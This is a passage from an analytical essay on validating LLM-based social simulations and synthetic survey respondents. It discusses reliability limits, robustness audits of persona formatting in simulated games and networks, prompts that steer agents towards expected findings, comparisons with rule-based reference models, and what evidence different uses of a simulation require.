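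Passing a consistency check doesn't show that the twins are accurate. Suppose the actual correlation is 0.20, about what Peng and colleagues found for their twins. The correlation between the stable parts is then 0.20/0.72, or 0.28. Making the twins perfectly consistent would raise the limit from 0.72 to √0.64, or 0.80, but would raise the correlation only from 0.20 to 0.28 × 0.80, or 0.22. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from twins that are consistently wrong about who is satisfied. A program that calculated each twin's answer from the nurse's staff number would have a reliability of 1, but its correlation with the nurses' answers would be about zero.

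"True score", the textbook term for the stable part, is misleading here. A twin's true score is the average answer it would give over many runs, and that average includes every stereotype the model applies to nurses.

The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts of the answers. Digital twins can break this assumption. If a nurse ticks the wrong box and the hospital puts that answer into her twin's prompt, the twin may repeat the mistake, and the correlation with her answers from that day can exceed the limit. Estimating reliability from two occasions also assumes that people's opinions didn't change in between and that they weren't repeating a remembered answer. Reliability also depends on the group, because the same amount of error lowers it more when people hardly differ.

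The inequality also covers only correlations, so twins that rate everything exactly one point too high can still reach the limit. If every twin gives the same answer, reliability is undefined because there is no variance to divide by. These twins would still appear perfectly consistent on the simplest test, which is to ask the same question again.

### Stable samples that don't match people

*Re-fielding Replicability of Silicon Sample-based Marketing Research*, by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, measured both consistency and agreement with humans. The researchers repeated a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves. They used ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini to produce 21 synthetic datasets, and recruited three human samples through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The 24 datasets have 123 variables and 11,648 observations, or about 485 observations per dataset.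 Their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises the study in *Consistently Wrong*.

They compared three ways of generating respondents:

| Source of the sample | Consistency between waves |
| --- | --- |
| One prompt that produces a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then expansion into a larger sample | 0.86 |
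| Human participants | 0.87 |

The consistency score is an average pass rate, so 0.86 presumably means that about 86% of the checks between waves found a match. The score applies to samples, not individuals, so a sample can pass if each week a third of its members like soya burgers, even if it is a different third each time.

The method that starts with personas matches human surveys on consistency, but the samples' average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. The gap between 0.86 for consistency and 0.50 for alignment may partly reflect how strict the consistency check is. Comparing the methods with each other avoids this problem. Better generation methods greatly improved consistency but improved alignment much less, so a researcher who chose a method by its consistency would have gained little accuracy.

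This is what we would expect from the inequality. A more careful procedure removes random variation between waves, but it doesn't change which kinds of people the model portrays as eating plant-based meat. If researchers also reuse the same personas each week, some of the stability comes from the list of personas rather than the model.

Consistency also varied with the type of question. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, while opinions of particular products, multi-question scales, and relationships between variables were much less so. Market researchers usually care most about the less stable results, such as whether people who worry about the climate are more willing to pay for a soya burger. An average over 123 variables can therefore hide inconsistency in the few that matter to them.

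The result comes from one topic, plant-based meat, and from paid online participants, who may differ from the general population. A model can probably be stable and wrong on other subjects too, and one clear case is enough to show that consistency can't replace a comparison with people.

### How inconsistent a simulated person should be

More consistency is not always better in a simulated respondent, because real people often change their answers. In the Twin-2K-500 data, people repeated about 82% of their answers, and some measures are much less stable. Nitsch (2022) found low reliability in measures of how rationally people make economic choices, across eight datasets with over 1,600 participants, so an agent that got the same rationality score every time would be unlike real people.

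Real people hold views that don't fit together, such as wanting lower taxes and more spending on everything. If a model gives every simulated Democrat the party's position on every issue, the answers will be very consistent, but the correlations between issues will be too strong. Similarly, the agents that Suchecki and Florès built from European survey profiles gave answers that followed from their profiles far more closely than real people's do.

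A better target is for agents to be as inconsistent as people are, measured separately for each kind of question. People almost never change their answer about how many children they have, but they may often change their opinion of a product they have never tried. Researchers can measure this by asking a few hundred people the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, and then doing the same with the agents. If people repeat 82% of their opinions, agents that repeat 99% are too rigid and agents that repeat 60% are too erratic.

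Matching people's overall level of consistency is a weak test on its own because it is easy to pass. An agent might always give the same answers to yes-or-no questions and agree with its human 72% of the time. If a program then flips each answer with a probability of 10%, the agent will repeat itself 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. This matches the human rate, but the agent's accuracy falls to 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 28%, or about 68%.

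Raising the temperature has much the same problem, because the added variation may not resemble human indecision. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for market researchers, makes a similar point about differences between respondents. Researchers can add variety through the prompt, but because they choose it themselves, it leaves out the unforeseen effects that a human sample would show.

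The pattern of changes is therefore more informative than their rate. People with weak opinions presumably change their answers more often than people with strong ones, and someone who changes an answer on a five-point scale is more likely to go from 4 to 3 than from 5 to 1. Researchers can check whether the agents change their answers on the same questions as people do and by similar amounts, a test that agents flipping answers at random would fail.

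Researchers can collect this benchmark even when they can't observe the simulated event. The hospital can't yet know how its nurses will react to the new shifts, but it can ask them twice about the current ones. Their answers about the new shifts will probably be less stable, because they haven't worked those shifts and may not have made up their minds. If the agents' answers about the new shifts were more stable than the nurses' answers about the current ones, that would be a reason to doubt the simulation.

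## Whether results survive changes to prompts, models and set-up

A simulation can give unstable results even if each agent is consistent with itself, because agents respond to each other. For example, a simulated nurse might complain about the new shifts slightly earlier in one run of a staff meeting than in another. If the next nurse reads the complaint and agrees, and a third reads both comments, the two meetings can end in different votes. The difference can also disappear if the other nurses ignore the complaint, and testing the nurses one at a time can't show which will happen.

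The result of a simulation can change for three reasons:

- **Chance.** The model picks its words partly at random, so the same meeting with the same prompts can end differently. Researchers can measure this by running the simulation many times.
- **Wording.** Researchers can describe the same nurses, rules and history differently, for example in a list instead of a paragraph.
- **Design.** Researchers can use a different model, add more nurses, or replace a show of hands with a secret ballot.

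A robustness audit reruns a simulation with changes that should not matter, to see whether its conclusion holds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) argues that claims from simulations should be no stronger than the audits that support them, and tests two simulations as examples. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) repeats the tests in more detail.

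### Two agents playing a game

The first simulation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player A cooperates | 3 points each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Player A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 point each |

In any round, defecting scores more points whatever the other player does. But two players who always cooperate get 3 points each per round, while two who always defect get 1. The game lasted ten rounds, so players could also punish a defection. Ye and colleagues had two copies of the same model play each other, 30 times per condition.

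The persona was always a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, written as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Ye and colleagues later published all the comparisons, with almost the same figures. These are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points:

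| Change of persona | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From prose to list | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
| From list to table | +74 | +63 | 0 | −6 |
| From prose to table | −1 | −14 | −36 | −8 |

The change from list to table best isolates the effect of layout, because both contain the same four phrases, such as "Adjust strategy to gain advantage", and the table only adds labels like "Goal" and "Style". The prose differs slightly from the list in wording as well as layout. GPT-5.2 and Claude mostly defected with the list but mostly cooperated with the table. A researcher who had compared only prose and table on GPT-5.2 would have found a difference of one point and concluded that layout made little difference.

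The gap of 75 points is too large to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 62 to 88. But the width of that interval implies that the gap varied between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of about 35 points, so a study that ran each version once could easily have found a gap of 40 points.

To find out what interaction adds, the researchers also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that copies its opponent's last move. Changing the persona from prose to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against these programs, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. Changing it from prose to table shifted cooperation by 59 points against the programs but only 1 against a copy. DeepSeek's apparent stability also depended on the opponent, because the change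 from prose to list shifted its cooperation by 10 points against the programs. Tests of single agents would have been a poor guide to how two of them would play each other.

These differences may not be due to interaction alone. When two copies play each other, both get the new persona. The prompt also describes each player's opponent as a model with the same instructions, whereas a model facing a program is told only that its opponent follows an unknown fixed policy. Describing the opponent as a copy might be enough to make a model cooperate.

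Describing the game differently had smaller effects. When the instructions called the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 percentage points more often than under the standard description. Its cooperation rate under the standard description was therefore at most 81%, whereas with the same prose persona it had cooperated 98% of the time in the persona experiment. The two experiments apparently worded the introduction to the game slightly differently. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by at most 6 points.

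### A hundred agents in a network

In the second simulation, 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, some agents see recent posts from their neighbours in the network and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. The agents' opinions never change, so the simulation can show whether they mostly interact with agents who agree with them, but not whether they become more extreme.

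The researchers measured the share H of reposts and replies that stayed within the same opinion group, and an index that corrects it for chance:

r = (H − E) / (1 − E)

E is the share expected if agents ignored each other's opinions. These are the results from May for GPT-5.2, with three starting networks that differ in how often neighbours share an opinion:

| Like-minded neighbours at the start | Share within groups (H) | Index (r) |
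| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest | 46.2% | 0.142 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 0.247 |
| Most | 53.8% | 0.287 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that an echo chamber appears only in the second and third networks, where H is above 50%. But there were three opinion groups (for, against and neutral), so 50% is not a natural dividing line. Solving the formula for E gives about 37% in the first network, so agents favoured their own group there too. In October, the researchers judged the evidence for an echo chamber inconclusive, because a change in strength doesn't show whether an echo chamber is present unless someone has defined a threshold.

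They also varied which agents had the most connections. The share within groups was 76% when supporters of regulation had the most and 69% when opponents did, so the pattern appeared in both cases but differed in strength.

An audit needs replicating as much as the simulation it checks, because some of this audit's results changed between May and October. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the index by 0.030, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the effect of showing more posts was 0.001 and the effect of more activity was 0.068. The two papers use different statistical tests, but this can't explain why the estimates changed.

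The October paper also tested the layout of the persona in this network. Replacing a bulleted profile with prose lowered GPT-5.2's index by 0.194. In May, the difference between the networks with the fewest and the most like-minded neighbours was 0.145, so layout had a larger effect than one of the main variables in theories of echo chambers. The agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but often directed it at a different agent, so a check of how often they posted or replied would have missed the change. The direction of the effect also depended on the model, as the share within groups fell by 5 points for GPT-5.2 and rose by 7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

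### An audit scheme and a ladder of claims

Ye and colleagues organise possible changes in a scheme called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It sorts changes of design into three levels:

| Level | What researchers can vary | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Model, content of the persona, reasoning, memory | Agents remember four rounds instead of two |
| Interaction | Who acts when, which actions exist, how an intervention works | Half of the agents are active in each round instead of 30% |
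| System | Network, feed, rules, size and mix of the population | Supporters of regulation have the most connections |

The scheme also covers wording in a broad sense: layout, instruction order, word choice, how the prompt presents past events, and the order of otherwise identical interactions.

No study can test all of this, so the researchers propose that the audit should become stricter as the claim becomes stronger. Their ladder has three steps:

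1. **Exploration.** The simulation suggests a hypothesis. Researchers should at least check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model.
2. **Mechanism.** The simulation is supposed to explain why something happens, for example that polarisation comes from people choosing like-minded contacts. This requires tests of agents, memory, interaction, environment and measurement.
3. **Policy.** The simulation is supposed to show what an intervention would do. This requires the strictest audit, because readers may take the result for a prediction.

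Open-ended simulations and high stakes also call for stricter audits. The ladder doesn't specify how many prompts, models or runs each step needs, so two researchers could both follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

A companion form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, gives a more specific procedure. Before seeing any output, researchers write down the claim, the planned changes and the result that would count as preserving the claim. They then report the size of each effect and judge whether the claim is robust, holds only under some of the social conditions tested, depends on how they implemented the simulation, or remains undecided. Specifying the criterion in advance would have avoided the problem with the 50% line.

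An obvious objection is that a full audit costs too much. The researchers answer that exploratory work needs only a light audit, and that others can still use a partial audit if it states what it left out. Ye and colleagues changed one feature of the game at a time, which can miss features that matter only in combination. The alternative is to test every combination and report the whole range of results, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis. This may be affordable for small simulations. With three personas, three descriptions of the game and four ways of showing its history, running each combination 30 times on each of four models would take 4,320 games and 86,400 calls to a model. A network of hundreds of agents would cost far more to test this way.

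### Instructions that dictate the result

Some published simulations fail a simpler test, because their prompts tell the agents to produce the finding. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, selected 42 papers from 2023 to 2025 and were able to assess 34 of them against six principles:

- **Profile:** agents differ in background, personality or values.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to each other, and not just to figures that the researcher supplies.
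- **Memory:** agents keep and update information over time.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions don't tell agents to show the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't recognise the experiment.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on real people, and not only with a theory.

The published share of studies that break at least one of the six principles is 90.7%, but three of the 34 met all six, which would make it 91.2%. By the researchers' coding, the average paper breaks nearly three.

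Some of the coding is hard to follow, so the specific failures are more informative than the percentage. For example, Smallville passes on realism although its villagers are fictional, and Hua and colleagues' First World War simulation fails although they scored it against the historical record.

Zhou and colleagues tested unawareness by giving five models the instructions from each paper and asking which social phenomenon the experiment was about. The models were right 47.6% of the time, and often did better than human annotators. This makes it a serious possibility that models recall the published finding while playing a character, although a model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge in the simulation.

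The same five models flagged 65.3% of the instructions as steering agents towards the expected result. When the researchers coded the papers themselves, they found such steering in only about half of them. They note that the models tended to flag personality descriptions, which human experts consider a legitimate way to make agents differ.

They then reran five published simulations under stricter conditions:

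| Subject | What they changed | Original version | Stricter version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed it | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Gave agents personalities and had them work out relationships from conversation | 61% of groups balanced | 34% balanced |
| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Meaning changed slowly | Meaning changed faster |
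| Following the majority | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents often switched answers | Agents switched much less |
| Friendships in a growing network | Hid how many friends each agent had, and let agents talk first | Weak fit to the expected pattern (R² = 0.56) | Close fit (R² = 0.93) |

The clearest result is from the fake news study, where the original prompt told agents to "demonstrate a similar tendency" to human confirmation bias. The study therefore can't be evidence that this bias arises by itself. Zhou and colleagues also changed five other words in each prompt, and the gap between the versions remained.

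But without human data, the rerun doesn't show that 33% is closer to the truth than 56%. Real people do have confirmation bias, and an agent without the instruction may be more sceptical than a real person. In the rerun, agents often asked for independent verification before believing a story.

The second experiment tests balance theory, which predicts that groups of three settle into stable patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". All five models recognised the theory, and some agents named it when explaining their decisions, but balance didn't disappear under the stricter conditions. The simulation started from all 64 possible arrangements of likes and dislikes, of which only five (8%) are balanced if feelings have to be mutual, so a final figure of 34% balanced would still be a clear move towards balance. The stricter version also used software to classify agents' descriptions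 of each other as positive or negative, and its errors could have made some balanced groups look unbalanced.

The instruction to pass on a message accurately is less clearly a flaw, since people who play this game usually try to get the message right. In the friendship network, the stricter conditions strengthened the expected pattern, in which a few agents have very many friends. Stricter conditions changed all five results but didn't always eliminate the original finding.

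### Comparison with a rule-based model

Another way to test a simulation is to give it a task with a known answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) adapted system identification, a method from control engineering. They treated the language model as a black box, fed it known inputs and compared its outputs with those of a reference model.

Their main reference is the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion change, in which people adopt the average opinion of those contacts who already think roughly as they do:

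xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over all contacts j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t, and ε is the largest difference that person will tolerate. Ju and colleagues simulated opinions about free markets and planned economies. Each step works as follows:

1. The program turns every opinion from a number into a phrase, such as "moderately in favor of" free markets, and the language model writes a post expressing it.
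2. Each agent reads the posts of contacts whose opinions are close enough to its own, and writes down its new opinion.
3. The language model converts this text back into a number.
4. The researchers compare the number with the one from the formula. The next step starts from the formula's numbers, so errors don't build up.

They then changed the prompt in two ways. The original first asked whether a post's direction was 1, with −1 as the answer otherwise, and then asked about its strength. The reworded version asked whether the direction was 1 or −1. The restructured version asked for a single score from −5 to 5. The table shows how often Llama 2 put an agent's new opinion on the wrong side, for networks of 20 agents:

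| Chance that two agents are connected | Original prompt | Reworded | Restructured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 23.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 11.8% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

Ju and colleagues emphasise the last row, where rewording had by far its largest effect. Restructuring the prompt caused serious errors in every network. In another test, removing line breaks and apostrophes reduced Llama 3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on the scale from −5 to 5, so the original prompt isn't always the best one.

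Both changes in the table affect only step 3, in which the model reads an agent's text and gives it a number. The instructions for writing posts and changing opinions stayed the same, so the simulated people may have behaved as before while the measurement went wrong. TRAILS treats measurement separately, so an audit limited to its categories could miss a failure like this.

Ju and colleagues define sensitivity as the difference between two prompts' average errors:

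S = |C(original prompt) − C(changed prompt)|

C is the average distance from the reference model, so it can hide instability. Two prompts that make equally large mistakes in opposite directions have a sensitivity of zero. Comparing their outputs directly would reveal the difference.

Agreement with the reference shows that a language model can carry out a specified rule and that the measurement works. This is a useful check before researchers use the same prompts where no reference exists. Some of the agreement is built in, however, because the program selects the posts close enough to count and the language model does only the averaging. Citing agreement as evidence of realism would also be circular unless somebody had validated the formula against human data.

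Comparisons can also be circular when two simulations share a component. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated AI companies, regulators, investors and customers to study what happens when a benchmark's organisers keep its questions secret. In one version, language models make the strategic decisions of the companies, regulators and investors. In the other, fixed rules determine those decisions. For 12 of 13 benchmarks, the two versions agreed on the direction in which secrecy changed the gap between the benchmark's scores and customers' satisfaction.

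This agreement is weaker support than it seems because both versions calculate scores with the same formula. In the rule-based version, the formula accounts for 93–96% of the change and the companies' decisions for very little. If the same is true of the language-model version, the two would have agreed almost regardless of what the models decided. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not test the scoring formula. Their reruns with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 don't test it either. Changing the set of benchmarks was more informative. Secrecy had widened the gap for medical and legal reasoning, but in rule-based runs it stopped doing so when the starting set included a test of expert knowledge.

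### What agreement between models is worth

If a conclusion reverses when researchers change the layout of a persona, they have no good reason to prefer one version, and the claim fails for that model. A weaker claim about the direction of an effect may still hold if only the size changes, as when a policy reduces hostility by 5% with one prompt and 40% with another.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, because models can share the same mistake. Suppose four models all predict that a policy will work, each is right 70% of the time, and success and failure seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds that the policy works are 0.7⁴ to 0.3⁴, or about 30 to 1. If they always make the same errors, four models provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

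Models from different companies have probably learned from many of the same books and websites, so the real odds are likely to lie in between. In the balance experiment, all five models recognised the theory, so any of them could have produced the expected result from memory, and agreement between them would have added little evidence. A model trained only on text from before the theory appeared in 1946 would be a more independent check, although such models are still weak. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the experiment is unfamiliar and social scientists would not have predicted the result.

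### Changes that people would react to

People also respond to how a situation is described, so a simulation that never reacted to wording would be unrealistic. Ye and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that have a counterpart in human life or social theory from those that don't. Researchers can ask whether a real participant would ever encounter the change. The layout of a persona should make no difference, because people don't experience their own personality as a formatted list. Line breaks and the format in which a program stores an agent's memories should make no difference either.

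A participant in the Prisoner's Dilemma reads a description of the game, and might well be more reluctant to "exploit" someone than to "defect". Ye and colleagues accept that this wording can legitimately affect cooperation, and say that claims should specify the wording used. But this doesn't show that models react to the wording as people do. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more with the moral wording, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, and only an experiment with human players could show which response is more realistic.

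It is sometimes hard to tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Ye and colleagues classify the number of posts in a feed as irrelevant to whether an echo chamber forms, but someone who sees ten posts instead of five has more people to reply to, and a real platform has to choose how many posts to show. Researchers who classify changes after seeing the results could also excuse every failure by calling the change relevant. The audit card therefore asks them to justify each classification, and they should do so in advance.

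Törnberg and colleagues' test of a bridging feed has both kinds of feature. No Twitter user is told to pick a post to react to emotionally, so rewording that instruction should not change which of the three feeds has the least hostility. Real users do read the day's news and argue about it, so if the bridging feed worked only on quiet news days, the finding could still be correct, but it would apply only to those days.

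## What evidence each use of a simulation requires

A designer and a regulator might use the same simulated social network, the designer to learn how people could abuse a new feature and the regulator to estimate how much harassment the feature will cause. If the simulation invents a form of abuse that never happens, the designer loses a few hours, but the regulator may write a bad rule. The simulation can therefore be valid for one and not the other, which is why Sargent's definition of operational validity refers to a stated purpose.

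*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, makes the same point about simulated students. A simulated student who makes typical mistakes may be good enough for training a tutoring program, but not for estimating how much real students will learn from it. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) cites the modeller Joshua Epstein, who listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, such as discovering new questions.

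Different uses call for different evidence:

| Use | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that says little about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting hypotheses | Stability across runs, wordings and models; how many earlier suggestions held up in human studies | Exact agreement with human averages |
| Estimating a population figure | Human answers to the same question or a very similar one | Believability, self-consistency, a plausible mechanism |
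| Explaining a mechanism | Several patterns matched at once; rival mechanisms that fail to match them | A match with one pattern; the agents' own explanations |
| Forecasting the effect of a policy | Correct advance predictions of similar policies; human trials of parts of the system; evidence for the mechanism | A match with how things are now; believability |

Li and Tao warn that readers treat a simulator as a model of what a policy would do even when researchers have tested it only as a source of plausible text.

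### Hypotheses and population figures

A suggestion from an inaccurate simulation can still be useful if someone can check it. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a tool for exploring policy scenarios with LLM agents. While using it, experts noticed that an evacuation plan's exit might be inaccessible to wheelchair users. Planners can confirm this by inspecting the route, so it doesn't matter whether the agents moved as a real crowd would.

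Testing a hypothesis about behaviour usually takes a human experiment, so it matters how many of the hypotheses suggested by a simulation are wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Jessica Hullman, David Broska, Huaman Sun and Aaron Shaw, cites a study that used language models to replicate 156 experiments in psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples.

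If one model had both of these rates and 100 out of 1,000 candidate hypotheses were true, it would flag 81 of the true ones and 747 of the 900 false ones. Only 9.8% of the flagged hypotheses would be true, so picking at random would work just as well. This calculation is pessimistic, because the two maximums may come from different models and some effects that were not significant in humans may be real. Statistical significance is a poor filter in any case, because researchers can add simulated people until even a tiny bias becomes significant. Choosing the hypotheses with the largest simulated effects is more promising.

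Taillandier and colleagues set four minimum conditions for exploratory work: a pattern should be stable across runs, persist when prompts are paraphrased, appear with other models, and be refutable by data. The first three are easy to check and correspond roughly to the lowest level in the hierarchy of claims that Ye and colleagues propose.

To estimate a population figure, researchers need human answers in addition to meeting these conditions, so that they can correct the simulation statistically. The simulation doesn't need a realistic mechanism to be useful, just as a barometer can help to forecast rain without causing it.

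### The right average with too little variety

Even an accurate average can give the wrong result for a group. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to join a protest, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must join first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed models of this kind in 1978.

In the first population below, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 starts, the person at 1 follows, and eventually everyone joins. The second population has the same average threshold, but nobody is willing to start.

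| Thresholds | Average | Standard deviation | People who join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person at each value from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Two people at each value from 25 to 74 | 49.5 | 14 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 49.5 | 29 | 1 |

If the first row is the real population and the second is the simulation, a researcher who compares only averages will find perfect agreement. Comparing standard deviations would reveal that mismatch, but not the difference between the first row and the third, in which one person's slightly higher threshold stops the protest after a single participant. When a few unusual people decide the outcome, researchers need data on those people in particular.

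Language models tend to produce populations like the one in the second row. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this tendency the "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, 14 of which compared their results with some ground truth. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variance, and seven of those nine found that the simulated populations varied less than real people.

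The figure of 14 is generous, because it includes two studies that compared their results only with earlier literature, not with data. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on variety, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of those checked both the average and the variance. The sample comes from leading AI conferences and other highly cited work, so it may not represent the whole field.

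Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether variety matters by asking whether the question could still be answered if every agent behaved like the average person. A question about whether average opinion will rise or fall may still be answerable. The question in the protest example isn't, because 100 people with a threshold of 49.5 would all stay at home.

When a simulation has too little variety, they advise researchers to claim only qualitative patterns for the group. Dave and colleagues likewise claim only patterns, not exact figures, about secret benchmarks. But qualitative claims can also be wrong. "Everyone joins" and "nobody joins" are both qualitative results, and the simulation above produces the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that current simulations may be unsuitable for studying such tipping points.

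### Different mechanisms behind the same pattern

Suppose 90% of replies on a platform stay within one political party. At least three mechanisms could produce that figure, and they have different implications for a bridging feed:

| Mechanism | Replies per opposing post seen, compared with own-side posts | Replies to opponents during a user's first months | Likely effect of a bridging feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
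| The feed rarely shows opposing posts | Equally common | Steady | Much more contact |
| People see opposing posts but ignore them | Much rarer | Steady | Little change |
| People reply to opponents, get insulted and give up | Rarer | Falling | More contact at first, then less |

Different mechanisms can produce the same group pattern, a problem modellers call equifinality. A simulation that reproduces the 90% shows one way it could arise. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks can be used to multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way.

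Pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues described in 2005, is the standard response. It requires a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once, at different levels and scales. In the table, the 90% describes the whole platform, the reply rate describes individual choices, and the third pattern describes how a user changes over the first months. All three mechanisms match the 90%, but each predicts a different combination of the other two patterns. If a wrong mechanism had a 50% chance of matching each of four unrelated patterns, it would match all four about 6% of the time.

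This method is harder to use when the mechanism is inside a language model. In a rule-based model, a researcher can set the probability of replying to an opponent and discard any value that produces the wrong patterns. A language model has no such setting, and it interprets a description of the rule instead of executing a fixed policy (*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, 2026). Telling agents to reply to opponents less often may also change their tone or choice of topics. Researchers therefore have to measure the instruction's effects before they can test the mechanism it was supposed to represent.

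Leakage makes this worse, because a model trained on descriptions of all four patterns may reproduce them without any of the right causes. Examining the model's internals can show how it arrives at an answer, but not whether people arrive at it in the same way.

Taillandier and colleagues recommend restricting the language model to a limited role inside an explicit rule-based simulation for research on mechanisms. They warn that this can lead to "physics washing", where a rigorous environment gives undeserved credibility to untested behaviour. They also propose a test of whether the agents' conversations contribute anything:

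1. Run the simulation and record how often the agents choose each action.
2. Replace them with simple agents that choose actions at random, with the same frequencies, and never respond to each other.
3. Keep the network and the rules unchanged, and run the simulation again.
4. Check whether the group results are the same, within a margin chosen in advance.

If they are, there is no evidence that the conversations explain the pattern. Taillandier and colleagues propose this but have not tried it.

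*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, by Patrick Zhao, David Huu Pham and Nicholas Vincent, offers a scale for how far a simulation has progressed towards an explanation. Each level keeps everything from the levels below it:

| Level | What the researchers add | Example: polarisation on a simulated platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply, but there is no particular pattern to explain |
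| 1 | A measurable target | The sentiment of posts separates into clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the program to real causes | Agents engage with posts they agree with, and the feed amplifies those posts |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis or the design | Survey data on political views, a real platform's ranking rule, and less polarisation when amplification is weaker |
| Ω | A complete and certain account of the mechanism | Unreachable |

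The level a simulation needs depends on its use. Level 1 may be enough to forecast polarisation on similar platforms, where researchers can compare the forecast with what happens. They can't make that comparison for an untried policy, so they need some reason to think that the simulation responds to change as people would. Zhao, Pham and Vincent therefore argue that testing new interventions requires at least Level 2.

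Level 3 is broad because any relevant evidence is enough to reach it, and the three researchers acknowledge that it needs refining. Their checklist helps because it includes whether the evidence could have contradicted the hypothesis. Survey data used to write the personas could not have done this, whereas a test that weakens the amplification could. However, that test identifies a cause only within the simulation, so it needs support from studies of real platforms.

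Forecasts of policy effects need the most evidence. *SocioVerse2* states that claims about real-world causal effects require external validation. Taillandier and colleagues consider precise forecasts unsupported when language models act without a theory-based framework. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) says that validation distinguishes a decision-making tool from a "Magic 8 Ball", a toy that gives random answers.

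### Informal checks or statistical guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from a simulation that has matched human results elsewhere. Anthis and colleagues support cautious use of simulations in exploratory research, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for lay people. Experts, whose forecasts were available for only some of the experiments, did about as well as GPT-4.

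This is good evidence that language models can predict experiments of this type. But as Anthis and colleagues point out, Hewitt and colleagues did not report how accurate GPT-4 was on the results that people found hard to predict, which would be the most useful for discovery.

Hullman and colleagues also accept exploratory use, although they doubt it will always save effort. They object when a simulation matches human results in one setting and researchers then treat simulated people as interchangeable with real ones in another. For confirmatory research, which is meant to establish whether a hypothesis is true, they want human data and a statistical correction with explicit assumptions.

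Hullman and colleagues mainly argue that small errors can be related to what is being studied. For example, a simulation can get the overall average right but exaggerate the gap between two parties. They cite a test in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but the estimate based on them was biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

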